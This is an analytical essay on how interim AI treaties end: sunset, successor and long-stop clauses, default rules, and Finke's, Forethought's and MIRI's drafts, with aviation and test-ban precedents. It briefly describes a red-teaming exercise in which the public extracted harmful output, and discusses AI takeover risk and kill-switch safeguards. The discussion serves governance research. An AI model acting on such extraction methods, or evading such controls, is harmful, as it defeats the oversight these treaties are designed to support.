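# Sunset and successor clauses in interim international AI governance: do temporary regimes persist?

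## How a temporary treaty ends: expiry dates, successor clauses and default rules

A sunset clause ends a law or an agreement on a set date unless someone acts to extend it. Legislatures write these clauses into statutes, often because a temporary law is easier to pass than a permanent one. Governments also write them into treaties, sometimes providing that the agreement lasts until a fuller treaty enters into force or a permanent organisation takes over, rather than until a set date. An interim arrangement is an agreement or body that its founders describe as temporary, pending something more permanent. The agreement or body meant to replace it is the definitive arrangement.

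Some proposals for international limits on AI take this interim form. Their proponents want restrictions or inspections soon and doubt that governments could agree on permanent rules in time, so they add an end date or a handover. Past temporary regimes in civil aviation, nuclear testing, trade, satellites, nuclear arms, whaling and Antarctic mining provide evidence on whether such regimes end when their founders intended.

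Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, compares exit provisions to a cheap insurance policy, because more states will ratify a treaty, and accept deeper commitments in it, if they can end their obligations when the bargain turns out badly. But a state that expects its partners to leave has less reason to spend money on compliance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sees a version of this problem in a fixed term for AI limits, since developers who felt sure that the limits would lapse could use the remaining time to prepare for a burst of work afterwards.

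### The clauses

One example in this section is a hypothetical treaty that sets up an International AI Inspectorate, which sends inspectors into data centres. All of the treaty's wording is invented.

A sunset clause might read, "This Agreement shall terminate on 31 December 2031 unless the Parties decide to extend it." Real sunset clauses differ in how much extension they allow. The United Nations drafting handbook *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003) reprints several. The Food Aid Convention of 1999 was to run until 30 June 2002, but its committee could extend it by up to two years at a time, any number of times, as long as a companion grain treaty stayed in force. The committee extended it in 2002 and again in 2003. The International Natural Rubber Agreement of 1987 was much stricter, with a five-year term and extensions of no more than two years in total.

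A successor clause keeps the agreement in force until a named future treaty or body takes over. Such a clause might read, "This Agreement shall remain in force until the Treaty on Advanced AI enters into force." If that treaty never enters into force, the Inspectorate continues to operate.

An acceptable-replacement clause looks similar but does not specify the substitute: "The inspection duties in Article 4 shall apply until the Parties agree on another system of verification." The parties have no text waiting for ratification, so they must first agree on what would be an acceptable replacement. A party that likes the present rules can keep rejecting alternatives, at least if agreement has to be unanimous.

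Drafters can limit the wait for a successor by setting a long-stop date, when the interim arrangement ends even if no successor exists. Such a clause might read, "This Agreement shall in any event terminate on 31 December 2036." The risk is then that the arrangement ends before a successor is in place, leaving a period with no inspections.

A review clause is the weakest of these devices. It requires the parties to re-examine the agreement by a certain time but does not end the agreement automatically. For example, a clause might say, "The Parties shall meet by 1 June 2030 to review the work of the Inspectorate." Under the Charter of the United Nations, a proposal to call a general conference to review the Charter went on the agenda of the General Assembly's tenth annual session if no such conference had met before then. No part of the Charter would lapse if the members then took no action.

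Sources differ on how common fixed terms are. According to the United Nations handbook, most treaties have no end date. Helfer cites a random sample of 146 treaties, drawn by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, in which two-thirds had a finite duration. Bilateral treaties probably account for much of the difference, because many of them have an initial term and the handbook deals almost entirely with multilateral ones.

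### What treaty law adds

When an agreement does not specify how it ends, lawyers turn to the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets default rules for other treaties. It entered into force in 1980 and has 119 parties, by the United Nations' count. It also applies to the founding treaties of international organisations, though an organisation's own rules take precedence.

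Article 54 sets the basic rule that a treaty can end in the way its own provisions lay down, or at any time if all the parties consent. The clauses above that end an agreement all use the first route. It follows, as Helfer notes, that a treaty with no termination clause continues indefinitely. This is so even if the negotiators told each other that the measure was temporary.

Under Article 56, a state may not withdraw on its own from a treaty that is silent on withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Even then, the state must give twelve months' notice. The meaning of "nature" has been disputed from the start. Helfer recounts how Humphrey Waldock, who worked on the draft for the United Nations' commission of international lawyers, tried to sort treaties into those that a state may leave and those that it may not. He put the founding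 treaties of international organisations in the first class and disarmament treaties in the second. A treaty creating an AI inspectorate could plausibly belong to both. The drafters dropped his lists, so a state that wanted to quit an AI treaty with no withdrawal clause would have an arguable case but no certainty. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave a human rights covenant that has no such clause. The UN Secretary-General took the view that it needed the consent of every other party, and in 2000 North Korea filed its overdue report under the covenant after all.

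Under Article 59, a treaty ends if all its parties conclude a later one on the same subject and either they intend the later one to govern or the two are too incompatible to apply together. If only twenty-eight of the Inspectorate's thirty parties join a new treaty, Article 59 does not apply. Under Article 30, the twenty-eight then follow the new treaty among themselves wherever the two texts conflict, but each still owes its old obligations to the other two. A successor clause avoids this problem because it ends the old agreement for every party under that agreement's own terms. The new treaty can also provide for the replacement of older ones. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 replaced a series of drug treaties going back to 1912, but only between the states that joined it.

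Article 62 allows a party to invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, the change radically transforms their remaining obligations, and they did not foresee it. Finke finds it hard to foresee what would meet these conditions for an AI agreement, but he gives one scenario that he thinks likely, in which a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the members have. That is a reasonable guess about the politics but a weak legal argument, because any competent negotiator would foresee an outsider catching up, and Finke himself recommends a withdrawal clause with that danger in mind. The procedure is also slow. The party must notify the others, normally wait at least three months, and go through dispute settlement if anyone objects.

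Finally, a treaty can be applied provisionally, meaning before it has formally entered into force. Article 25 permits this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states otherwise agree. A state can normally stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. Some treaties make leaving even easier, and the International Law Commission (2021) has collected examples, including a clause under which a party's written notice takes effect on the first day of the next month. Article 25 sets no time limit, so states may keep applying a treaty provisionally as long as none of them objects and the treaty has not entered into force.

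### The default rule

The default rule determines what happens to the arrangement if the parties fail to reach a decision. It matters more than any other provision in the final clauses.

Suppose the Inspectorate has thirty parties, close to the size of the group Finke assumes for an AI agreement (the NATO members and China). Each party decides independently and favours continuing with probability 0.95. Under a sunset clause with unanimous renewal, the Inspectorate survives only if all thirty vote to continue, which has a probability of 0.95^30, or about 21%. If the Inspectorate instead continues unless all thirty vote to end it, the same preferences give a 0.05^30 probability that it ends, which is less than 1 in 10^39.

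The table adds a rule with a two-thirds vote, and a second set of parties who mostly dislike the Inspectorate.

| Rule | Chance of survival if each party favours continuing with probability 0.95 | Chance of survival if each party favours continuing with probability 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ends unless all 30 vote to renew | 21% | practically nil |
| Ends unless at least 20 of 30 vote to renew | above 99.99% | practically nil |
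| Continues unless all 30 vote to end it | practically 100% | 96% |

The default rule can therefore make an unpopular body more likely to survive than a popular one. In the bottom right cell, each party has a 90% chance of wanting to end the Inspectorate, but it still survives 96% of the time because the chance that all 30 parties want to end it is only about 4% (0.9^30). Article 54 supplies the same rule as the bottom row when a treaty has no termination clause.

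The middle row shows why drafters of working agreements often avoid unanimity. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 2000, which the United Nations reprints in part, neither extension nor termination required every member's consent. A majority of members with a large enough share of the votes could extend the agreement, for up to six years in total, or terminate it.

A successor clause with no long-stop date also belongs near the bottom row. Even if all the parties want the definitive treaty in principle, the interim body continues until enough of them have negotiated, signed and ratified it. Each of those steps can stall without anyone voting to keep the interim body.

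The model is crude, mainly because it assumes that states decide independently. States watch each other, and a serious AI accident would push most of them the same way at once. If all thirty always moved together, unanimous renewal would succeed 95% of the time instead of 21%. States also bargain, so twenty-nine governments that want renewal can offer the thirtieth money, technology or a seat on the governing board, and they will often prefer that to losing the Inspectorate. But the prospect of such an offer gives even a satisfied government a reason to feign reluctance, so the share of parties that threaten a veto may well exceed the 5% that would really prefer to end the treaty.

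Large states can also put pressure on the others. Helfer describes how the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s, taking its funding with it, to make the other members change course, and later rejoined both. In the mid-2000s the European Union told states that wanted to join it to denounce their investment treaties with the United States, though it later settled for amendments. Such pressure can produce a unanimous vote that would seem unlikely from the arithmetic alone, but it helps much less when the holdout is itself the large state. Private interests would apply pressure too, and Finke expects that a known expiry date would give them a moment around which to organise their lobbying.

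All this can raise or lower the 21% figure considerably, but it doesn't change the default, which determines who must build a coalition. Under a sunset clause, the arrangement's supporters must assemble one by a deadline, whereas under a successor clause the task falls to its opponents, who have no deadline.

### Survival on paper and in substance

An arrangement persists on paper if it still formally exists, and in substance if it still constrains what its parties do. Arrangements often persist in one sense but not the other.

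Suspension is the clearest legal case of a treaty that "still subsists", in the words of the United Nations handbook, while the parties stop applying it. Neglect can have a similar effect without any formal step. The Paris Agreement on climate change remained fully in force while most governments missed the February 2025 deadline for new emissions plans. Finke points out that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted them by September.

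An AI agreement could remain in force but lose its effect even if every party complied fully. Finke considers an agreement that caps the computing power a developer may use to train a model. He argues that such a cap would not halt progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models within the limit. An unchanged cap would therefore restrain progress less each year. Raising the cap would weaken the agreement faster, and a high enough cap would in effect end it, even if its text, secretariat and annual meetings remained.

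A treaty's rules can also outlast the treaty. Some investment treaties protect existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after termination, according to Helfer. Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty must still obey any rule in it that binds the state independently of the treaty, for instance as customary law. Parties may voluntarily keep observing expired limits as long as each sees the others doing so.

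If an arrangement's term ends on a fixed date, it is easy to tell whether the arrangement has outlasted it. Extensions count as outlasting the term unless the founders planned on them. If the term ends with an event, the legal definition is of little use, because an Inspectorate that must last until the Treaty on Advanced AI enters into force is still within its term after fifty years of waiting. A better measure is how long the founders expected to wait, which they may have indicated in a preamble, a deadline for the successor talks, a three-year budget or statements during the negotiations. If they expected three years and the body is still operating after fifteen, it has outlasted its intended term, although no one has broken the treaty. A body has also outlasted its term if it continues after the event has happened or after the talks meant to produce the event have permanently collapsed.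 If the founders left no sign of how long they expected to wait, researchers can report only how long the arrangement lasted.

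## Proposed AI treaties that plan for their own end or replacement

Most proposals to limit AI development assume that governments will one day lift the limits, but drafters have few treaties to copy. Finke examined the termination clauses of nine arms and environmental agreements and found none that ends the agreement because it has achieved its purpose. The clauses mainly cover states that want to leave before then.

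Three recent drafts plan further ahead. Finke's own recommendation, from June 2026, is a limit on computing power that ends after five years. In January 2026 Forethought, a research organisation, drafted a treaty for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any job a person can. Its members would have to agree on permanent arrangements by 2045. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft for a halt in development with no end date, although its authors also expect development to resume eventually.

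### Five years to agree on conditions

In Finke's terms, meeting a relaxation condition raises the limit on computing power, and meeting a termination condition ends the agreement.

Under his recommendation, the parties accept the limit at once and set up an organisation that has five years to propose conditions for relaxing it. These must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties accept the conditions, the agreement moves into a second phase, in which the limit stays until they are met. If the parties cannot agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

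Finke's model for postponing the hard question is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its parties were not yet sure enough to commit to specific emissions cuts, so they committed to research, and binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. He thinks AI moves too fast for states to wait in this way. His agreement therefore imposes the limit from the start and postpones only the conditions for loosening it. This also lets the parties see how the limit affects safety research before they decide on those conditions.

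He judges each type of condition by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the condition holds only if the parties have really dealt with the risks, even though companies will try to satisfy its wording and opponents of AI may try to keep the limit in place.
- **Verifiability:** all parties can tell whether the condition holds.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a state that changes its mind about AI has a plausible way out, which makes it less likely to cheat.
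- **Precedent:** earlier treaties have used such a condition successfully.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order depends on his assumptions that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and that they expect large economic gains from it. Governments that fear AI less would give more weight to the other three criteria. His grades are as follows.

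| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| No recent incidents of harm from AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
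| Conditions left for the parties to specify later | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

The grades are Finke's own judgement, but they explain his recommendation. Only progress in preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, gets a high grade for accuracy, and nobody can yet define a test for it. In one experiment Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI model produce harmful output, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that used "nobody succeeds on all ten" as its condition would have had opposite results depending on who ran the test. Finke therefore combines a fixed time limit, which gets a low grade for accuracy, with a promise to specify a better condition later.

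If the parties reach year five without agreeing on the conditions or the extension, the limit most likely lapses, because Finke writes that the agreement "should end after 5 years". His wording is slightly ambiguous, though, and could be read as requiring agreement even to terminate. The same would happen in year seven, since he provides for only one extension. A real treaty should state explicitly that the limit lapses without agreement, because a government that wanted to keep it would argue for the other reading.

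This default favours any government that wants to resume unrestricted development. If that government accepts the proposed conditions, the limit remains until they are met, which could take decades. If it refuses, the limit expires in year five, or in year seven if it has agreed to the extension. It has little reason to accept any condition unless the other parties can offer it something or threaten it. Governments that want to keep the limit may have to settle for very weak conditions, because the alternative is no limit.

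Finke wants all parties to approve the conditions so that they are neither too lax nor too strict. But under his default, vetoing the conditions removes the limit, so the veto works well for governments that find them too strict but not for cautious governments that find them too lax.

It is harder to predict which governments would want the limit to lapse. Finke assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. The leader might want the limit to end because it expects to win, or to continue because it makes catching up harder for others. A state that had spent the five years building data centres could also change its position.

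Even if no party used its veto strategically, thirty parties deciding independently would each need about a 97.7% chance of accepting the conditions to have an even chance of all agreeing. Finke suggests that the parties could instead name a subset of members whose agreement is enough. That would remove most of the potential holdouts, but any credible subset would include the United States and China, whose refusals matter most.

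### Four months' notice

Finke would also let a state withdraw on four months' notice if it cites extraordinary events. He bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members need enough time to stay ahead. The fastest plan for a data centre of about a gigawatt takes 12 months, but builders have completed one frontier facility in around four, and Finke uses the lower figure. Four months is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and a co-author analysed in 2010, so it is short but not unusual.

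The calculation works only if a member gives notice as soon as construction begins. If it waits two months, the limit still binds it for two months after the outsider has finished building, although the outsider then has to train its model. Finke acknowledges that construction may get faster. He also assumes that the members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's chip purchases. Good monitoring would weaken the case for such a short period.

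The withdrawal clause also weakens the five-year term, because a government willing to claim that an extraordinary event has occurred is in practice committed for only four months at a time. Finke assigns no one to judge such claims, and states still disagree over whether North Korea validly used a similar clause to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Finke would leave out the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships after the First World War. But that treaty is a poor argument against exit rights because, by his own account, any party could end it by giving notice after a minimum term. Several parties violated it in spirit or outright, and Japan eventually gave notice.

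### An interim project with a deadline

The treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would create an organisation that hires one or more companies to build AGI. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would need the organisation's approval to train their own models with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation). Forethought published the draft as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

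The preamble makes the treaty interim. Its members must make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI being developed or by 2045, whichever comes first.

The draft sets a 2045 deadline for negotiations but no long-stop date on which the interim arrangement would end. It has no provision for a missed deadline and no termination clause, so the arrangement, including the organisation and the restriction on outside training, would most likely stay in force after 2045. A member could complain that the others had broken a promise, but the interim rules would still bind it. Forethought models the project on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began under interim agreements in 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that those agreements required the US government to convene negotiations on permanent ones and laid down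 principles for the result. The draft AGI treaty does not make anyone responsible for convening the talks or set principles for their outcome.

The United States would gain most from a missed deadline. Votes are proportional to equity, and it holds 52%, enough to take ordinary decisions alone. The other founders hold 15% between them, countries in good standing hold 10%, and later members can buy the remaining 23%. Amending the treaty takes two-thirds of the votes, so the other shareholders, with 48% together, cannot replace the interim rules by amendment without American consent. If they proposed a new treaty instead, the United States could decline to join it.

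The voting rules may let the United States rewrite the treaty alone. Companies can buy part of the 23% but get no votes, and the draft leaves open whether their shares still count towards the total. If they don't count and companies buy the whole 23%, the United States has 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes, just above two-thirds. Elsewhere in the note, Forethought proposes that major decisions also require agreement from two-thirds of the founding members, which would prevent this, but the treaty text omits that requirement.

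### Why Forethought wants the arrangement to be temporary

Forethought's main reason is that the project might turn into a world government, a possibility that *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026) discusses. The project's board would decide what rules its AGI follows. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, the project could gain enough advantage to dominate every other state unless those states acted fast. The board's voting rules, which the founders chose to get a deal signed, would then be the world's constitution. Forethought thinks people would design such a constitution much better after more thought and with help from advanced AI, so the founders should not try to settle it at the start.

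In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the forum version of the note, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) want fixed voting shares, because rapid population growth may become possible after AGI and a country could otherwise gain power by increasing its population. But fixed shares could become very disproportionate over time. MacAskill and Hadshar give the difficulty of such design questions as another reason to keep the first arrangement temporary.

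A promise to renegotiate can also make a first agreement easier to reach, because governments can accept an unequal deal more easily if they expect another chance to negotiate. According to Forethought, such a promise was needed to get a quick agreement on Intelsat that favoured the United States.

All of this supports temporary rules, but the deadline would be hard to enforce in the scenario that worries Forethought. Forethought acknowledges that the project would then choose whether to give power back to other actors. The members could still be negotiating five years after AGI, when the project might already have had superintelligence for years. One reader, damc4, objected in reply to MacAskill and Hadshar that nobody has tested existing forms of government in conditions where elected officials could seize so much power so quickly.

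Forethought proposes physical safeguards against an American takeover. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and it would take two-thirds of the founders to decrypt the model. If these safeguards worked, they could give the smaller members real bargaining power in the final talks. But the treaty text includes neither and requires only that half of the computing power be outside the United States.

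Waiting can also rule out deals that benefit both sides only while the outcome is uncertain, according to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026), a post introducing a separate Forethought paper. A homeowner and an insurer can make a deal before lightning strikes the house but not afterwards. Similarly, governments that do not know who will gain most from AGI might all agree to share the gains, but five years later the winner would have much less reason to agree.

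The founders could answer this objection and still leave the detailed constitution for later, if they agreed now on how the final talks will vote, what minimum share each country will keep, and what happens if the talks fail. For example, the American share could fall automatically from 52% to 40% on the deadline unless the members had agreed otherwise. That would give the United States a reason to finish the talks on time, but also a reason to refuse to sign. Forethought chose the 52% share to make the project acceptable to the United States.

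### Who declares AGI?

The five-year period starts when AGI is developed, and an expert committee decides when that has happened "if necessary". Forethought defines AGI as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can do "essentially all economically useful tasks that human beings can do", and do them more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise.

Each part of the definition is open to dispute. The word "essentially" allows an unspecified number of exceptions. Economically useful tasks include plumbing and nursing, so one government could insist that the definition requires capable robots while another thought that software was enough. Under the cost condition, AI might meet the definition because electricity or chips became cheaper, without any new model. Costs also differ between countries, so a system cheaper than an engineer in California may not be cheaper than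 an engineer in Kenya.

Forethought used a different definition in 2025, which covered only cognitive tasks and required performance equal to that of the most capable humans, with no condition on cost. An expensive system that could do all office work but no manual work might be AGI under the 2025 definition but not under the 2026 one. Experts who agree on what the system can do could therefore still disagree by years on when the countdown begins.

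The committee does not solve this problem, because the draft does not specify who appoints it, how it votes or who decides that it is necessary. Forethought lists the major decisions that need two-thirds of the votes, such as when to deploy a model and whether a country is in good standing. Convening the committee and choosing its members are not on the list, so they would need only a simple majority, which the United States has on its own. The United States also has the most to lose from permanent arrangements, and it could choose who decides when they are due.

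Because of the 2045 date, a dispute over whether AGI has arrived can delay the deadline by several years but not indefinitely. If AGI arrives in 2030 and the committee recognises it at once, the deadline is 2035. If the committee does not recognise it until 2037 and counts from then, the deadline moves to 2042. Recognition after 2040 has no effect, because 2045 comes first. A safer draft would appoint the committee before anyone had a stake in a particular system, let a minority of members call for a ruling, and treat the AGI threshold as crossed if the committee failed to rule within, say, six months.

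### A halt of unlimited duration

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, goes much further than Finke's proposal. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone with a chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that makes AI more capable or more efficient to train.

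Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration, but the halt is meant to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. The proposal suggests this could take decades and offers several conditions for lifting the halt. Researchers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, should have years of demonstrated success and a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments should have strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and there should be a cautious global AI project under international monitoring. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

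These conditions appear in the agreement's explanatory text, but no article in MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen articles makes them a test for ending the halt. Ending it would instead require an amendment, which needs the consensus of an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China. Other parties can recommend amendments, but the council does not have to adopt them. A review conference meets every three years but cannot end the halt. The agreement's technical body can change training thresholds more easily, subject to the council's veto.

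If the council cannot agree, the halt continues, so either of the two powers can keep it in force alone, whether because it still fears superintelligence or because it fears that its rival would win a renewed race. Writing the suggested conditions into the treaty would only partly help. Finke rates progress in safety research as an accurate condition for ending the halt but only a moderately verifiable one, and he expects governments to resist leaving such a judgement to experts who may weigh the risks differently. He also warns that if a global project must include a particular state before the limits end, that state can prolong them by staying out.

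Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with no end date. They cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for unlimited duration, but the deeper reason is their view of alignment. They argue that researchers can learn from failures only while AI systems are too weak to take over. At some level of capability, a failure becomes irreversible, so researchers would get just one chance to find out whether their methods still work. Nobody can say in advance when researchers will be ready for that test, and a fixed end date might force them to take it too early.

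Some researchers think a pause of a few years would be enough, because AI systems could do much of the alignment research themselves, perhaps completing ten years of human work in one. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if the developer were cautious enough, but they consider it an irresponsible gamble because early AGI may not be able to solve such hard problems quickly, and people may not be able to trust or control it.

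The disagreement over end dates is therefore largely about whether it is worse to risk lifting the limits too early, with a fixed term, or keeping them for decades after the danger has passed, with an open-ended one. If lifting them too early is likely to cause human extinction, as the MIRI authors believe, the risk of keeping them too long is worth taking. Someone who thinks the danger is much lower would worry more about the medicines and economic growth that a needless halt would delay.

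Scher and colleagues make a strong case that the MIRI agreement needs its research ban, as well as a limit on computing power, if it is to last. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at Finke's limit after five years would match one that needed 243 times the limit at the start. Finke accepts that progress continues under a limit on computing power alone, but this estimate suggests that most of the restraint could be gone before his five years are up. The research ban is meant to prevent this, but it is the hardest part of the MIRI agreement to verify because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, a few people with ordinary hardware could work on a new approach in secret.

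A state may withdraw from the treaty if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that time it must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. If it works towards superintelligence after leaving, the remaining parties may still take "Protective Actions", which could mean sabotage or, as a last resort, air strikes. *Article XV* of a related treaty text from If Anyone Builds It has nearly identical terms, with a body called the ISIA overseeing the exit.

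Notice periods serve opposite purposes in Finke's proposal and the MIRI agreement. Finke's is short so that members can leave quickly and stay ahead if an outsider starts to catch up. Under the MIRI agreement, members would respond to such an outsider with sanctions or force, and the long notice period gives them time to disarm a state that leaves.

These terms would probably deter a small country. They are less credible against the United States or China, because air strikes on a nuclear power's data centres could start the kind of war an AI treaty should help to avoid. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options, including kill switches that would let the two powers shut down each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

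### A pause that depends on the model

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Government AI safety institutes would audit every model above a threshold of computing power, and member states would have to pause development of any model the institutes found to pose an unacceptable risk, but there would be no general halt. The listed provisions include no duration, withdrawal terms or procedure for ending a pause, so the treaty would presumably continue indefinitely.

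The proposal by Scholefield and colleagues still needs a default rule for when the institutes are unsure whether a model's risk is acceptable. They write that the institutes should be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which suggests that development stops in such cases. But they require a pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that it continues. The institutes would often be unsure, because evaluations of AI are immature, as the same paper stresses. One proposal that the paper reviews is clearer. It would prohibit the most dangerous development "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available", much like an acceptable-replacement clause.

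The table compares the four proposals. Where a draft leaves the default open, the entry gives the most likely reading.

| Proposal | Trigger for ending or replacing the arrangement | Who decides | Default if nobody decides | Long-stop date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finke: limit on computing power | Five years pass; the parties may accept relaxation conditions for a second phase | All parties, or a named subset, on proposals from a new organisation | The limit lapses | Year 5, or year 7 if extended; none after the parties accept conditions |
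| Forethought: international AGI project | Five years after AGI or 2045, whichever is sooner | An expert committee dates AGI "if necessary"; no stated rule for adopting definitive arrangements | The interim treaty continues | None; 2045 is only a deadline for agreement |
| Scher and colleagues: halt to superintelligence | AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | The Executive Council by consensus, initially the United States and China | The halt continues | None |
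| Scholefield and colleagues: conditional pause | None for the treaty; a finding of unacceptable risk starts a pause for one model | AI safety institutes | The treaty continues; unclear for a model whose risk is in doubt | None |

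## Bodies that exist until a treaty enters into force: civil aviation and the nuclear test ban

Forethought's draft AGI treaty would keep an interim organisation running until its members agree on permanent arrangements. Governments have used this design before. In 1944 they created a provisional aviation body to last until a permanent convention entered into force, and its successor replaced it after 22 months. In 1996 they created a commission to prepare for the nuclear test ban treaty, to last until the treaty's members had held their first conference. That conference has never met, so the commission still exists almost thirty years later.

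### Civil aviation, 1944 to 1947

In November 1944 delegates from 52 nations met in Chicago to write rules for air travel after the war. They produced the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which would create a permanent International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) once 26 states had ratified it. The delegates thought ratification might take as long as three years, according to ICAO, so they also drew up an Interim Agreement that set up a Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization (PICAO) in the meantime.

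The UK Foreign Office's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1953) reprints both texts. Under the Interim Agreement, PICAO would exist until "a new permanent convention" on civil aviation had entered into force or a further conference had "agreed upon other arrangements". Its term could "in no event exceed three years" from the agreement's entry into force. One sentence combines a successor clause, an acceptable-replacement clause and a long-stop date.

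Within six months, the Interim Agreement had the 26 acceptances it needed. A second deadline in the agreement probably helped. The Chicago conference had elected states to PICAO's first Council, its governing board, but a state lost its seat if it did not accept the agreement within six months of 7 December 1944. Twenty states kept their seats, and nine of them accepted between 29 May and 6 June 1945, just before the deadline. The agreement entered into force on 6 June, so its three-year limit would expire in June 1948.

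PICAO was a "technical and advisory" body. Its Council could recommend standards, register aviation agreements and collect statistics. It could arbitrate a dispute only if all the parties asked. Members promised to apply its recommendations as rapidly as possible and to recognise each other's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates. Any member could leave on six months' notice.

Members kept some of these promises but not others. The New Zealand Delegation's *Interim Assembly Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization* (1946) describes the first general meeting, which 44 member states attended in Montreal in May and June 1946. By then there was widespread evidence that members were applying the recommended standards for airworthiness, radio aids, traffic control, maps and accident investigation. But hardly any had sent in the traffic statistics they owed, partly because war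 had disrupted their air services.

PICAO also failed to settle which airlines could carry paying passengers on which routes. The Chicago conference could not agree on this and left it to PICAO to study. In Montreal the United States rejected any general agreement that did not let airlines carry substantial traffic between foreign countries, and the meeting sent the subject back for another year of work. The dispute did not delay the permanent convention, because the Chicago delegates had left these matters out of it.

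Ratification was slow at first. The table counts the deposits listed by the UK Foreign Office, except Liechtenstein's, which ICAO's count of 26 also appears to exclude.

| Date | States that had ratified or joined the convention |
|---|---|
| End of 1945 | 3 |
| 21 May 1946, when the Montreal meeting opened | 8 |
| End of 1946 | 14 |
| 28 February 1947 | 18 |
| 1 March 1947 | 25 |
| 5 March 1947 | 26 |

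The jump in ratifications on 1 March 1947 was planned. Britain, New Zealand and several European countries belonged to an older aviation treaty, signed in Paris in 1919, and the new convention required its members to leave that treaty. These countries wanted a common ratification date so that they could join the permanent organisation and sit on its Council from the start. The United States strongly opposed this and wanted all states to ratify as soon as they could, whatever the effect on members of the Paris treaty. As a compromise, the meeting urged members to ratify as soon as possible and to deposit their ratifications together on 1 March. The resolution (copy from the National Library of New Zealand) also asked each member to tell the Council early whether it expected to meet that date.

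Seven states deposited their ratifications on the day. Spain deposited the twenty-sixth on 5 March, and the convention entered into force thirty days later, on 4 April 1947. PICAO's maximum term still had 14 months to run.

The Interim Agreement transferred PICAO's records and property to ICAO. The Montreal meeting had also directed PICAO's organs to carry on until ICAO replaced them, so the old Council held its last session from 29 April to 7 May, after PICAO's term had legally ended. ICAO's Assembly opened on 6 May, and on 28 May its new Council elected Edward Warner, the old Council's president, to the same post. Albert Roper stayed on as Secretary General.

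PICAO therefore ended legally, but most of it continued. Its founders wanted this outcome and had modelled its structure on that of the planned permanent body. The best example of an interim body ending on time is thus one whose leaders, staff and work survived the change, so its leaders and staff had little reason to resist it.

### The test-ban commission, 1996 to the present

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests above ground, underwater and in space, but the nuclear powers continued to test underground. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear explosions. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the negotiators in Geneva needed consensus and failed to reach it because India objected. The treaty's supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September 1996.

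On 19 November the states that had signed the treaty set up a Preparatory Commission for the organisation that would enforce it. Under the CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), the commission "shall remain in existence until the conclusion of the first session" of the conference of the treaty's parties. At that session the commission hands its assets, debts and functions to the permanent organisation. The clause works much like PICAO's, but it sets no final date and does not let the signatories end the commission by agreeing on other arrangements.

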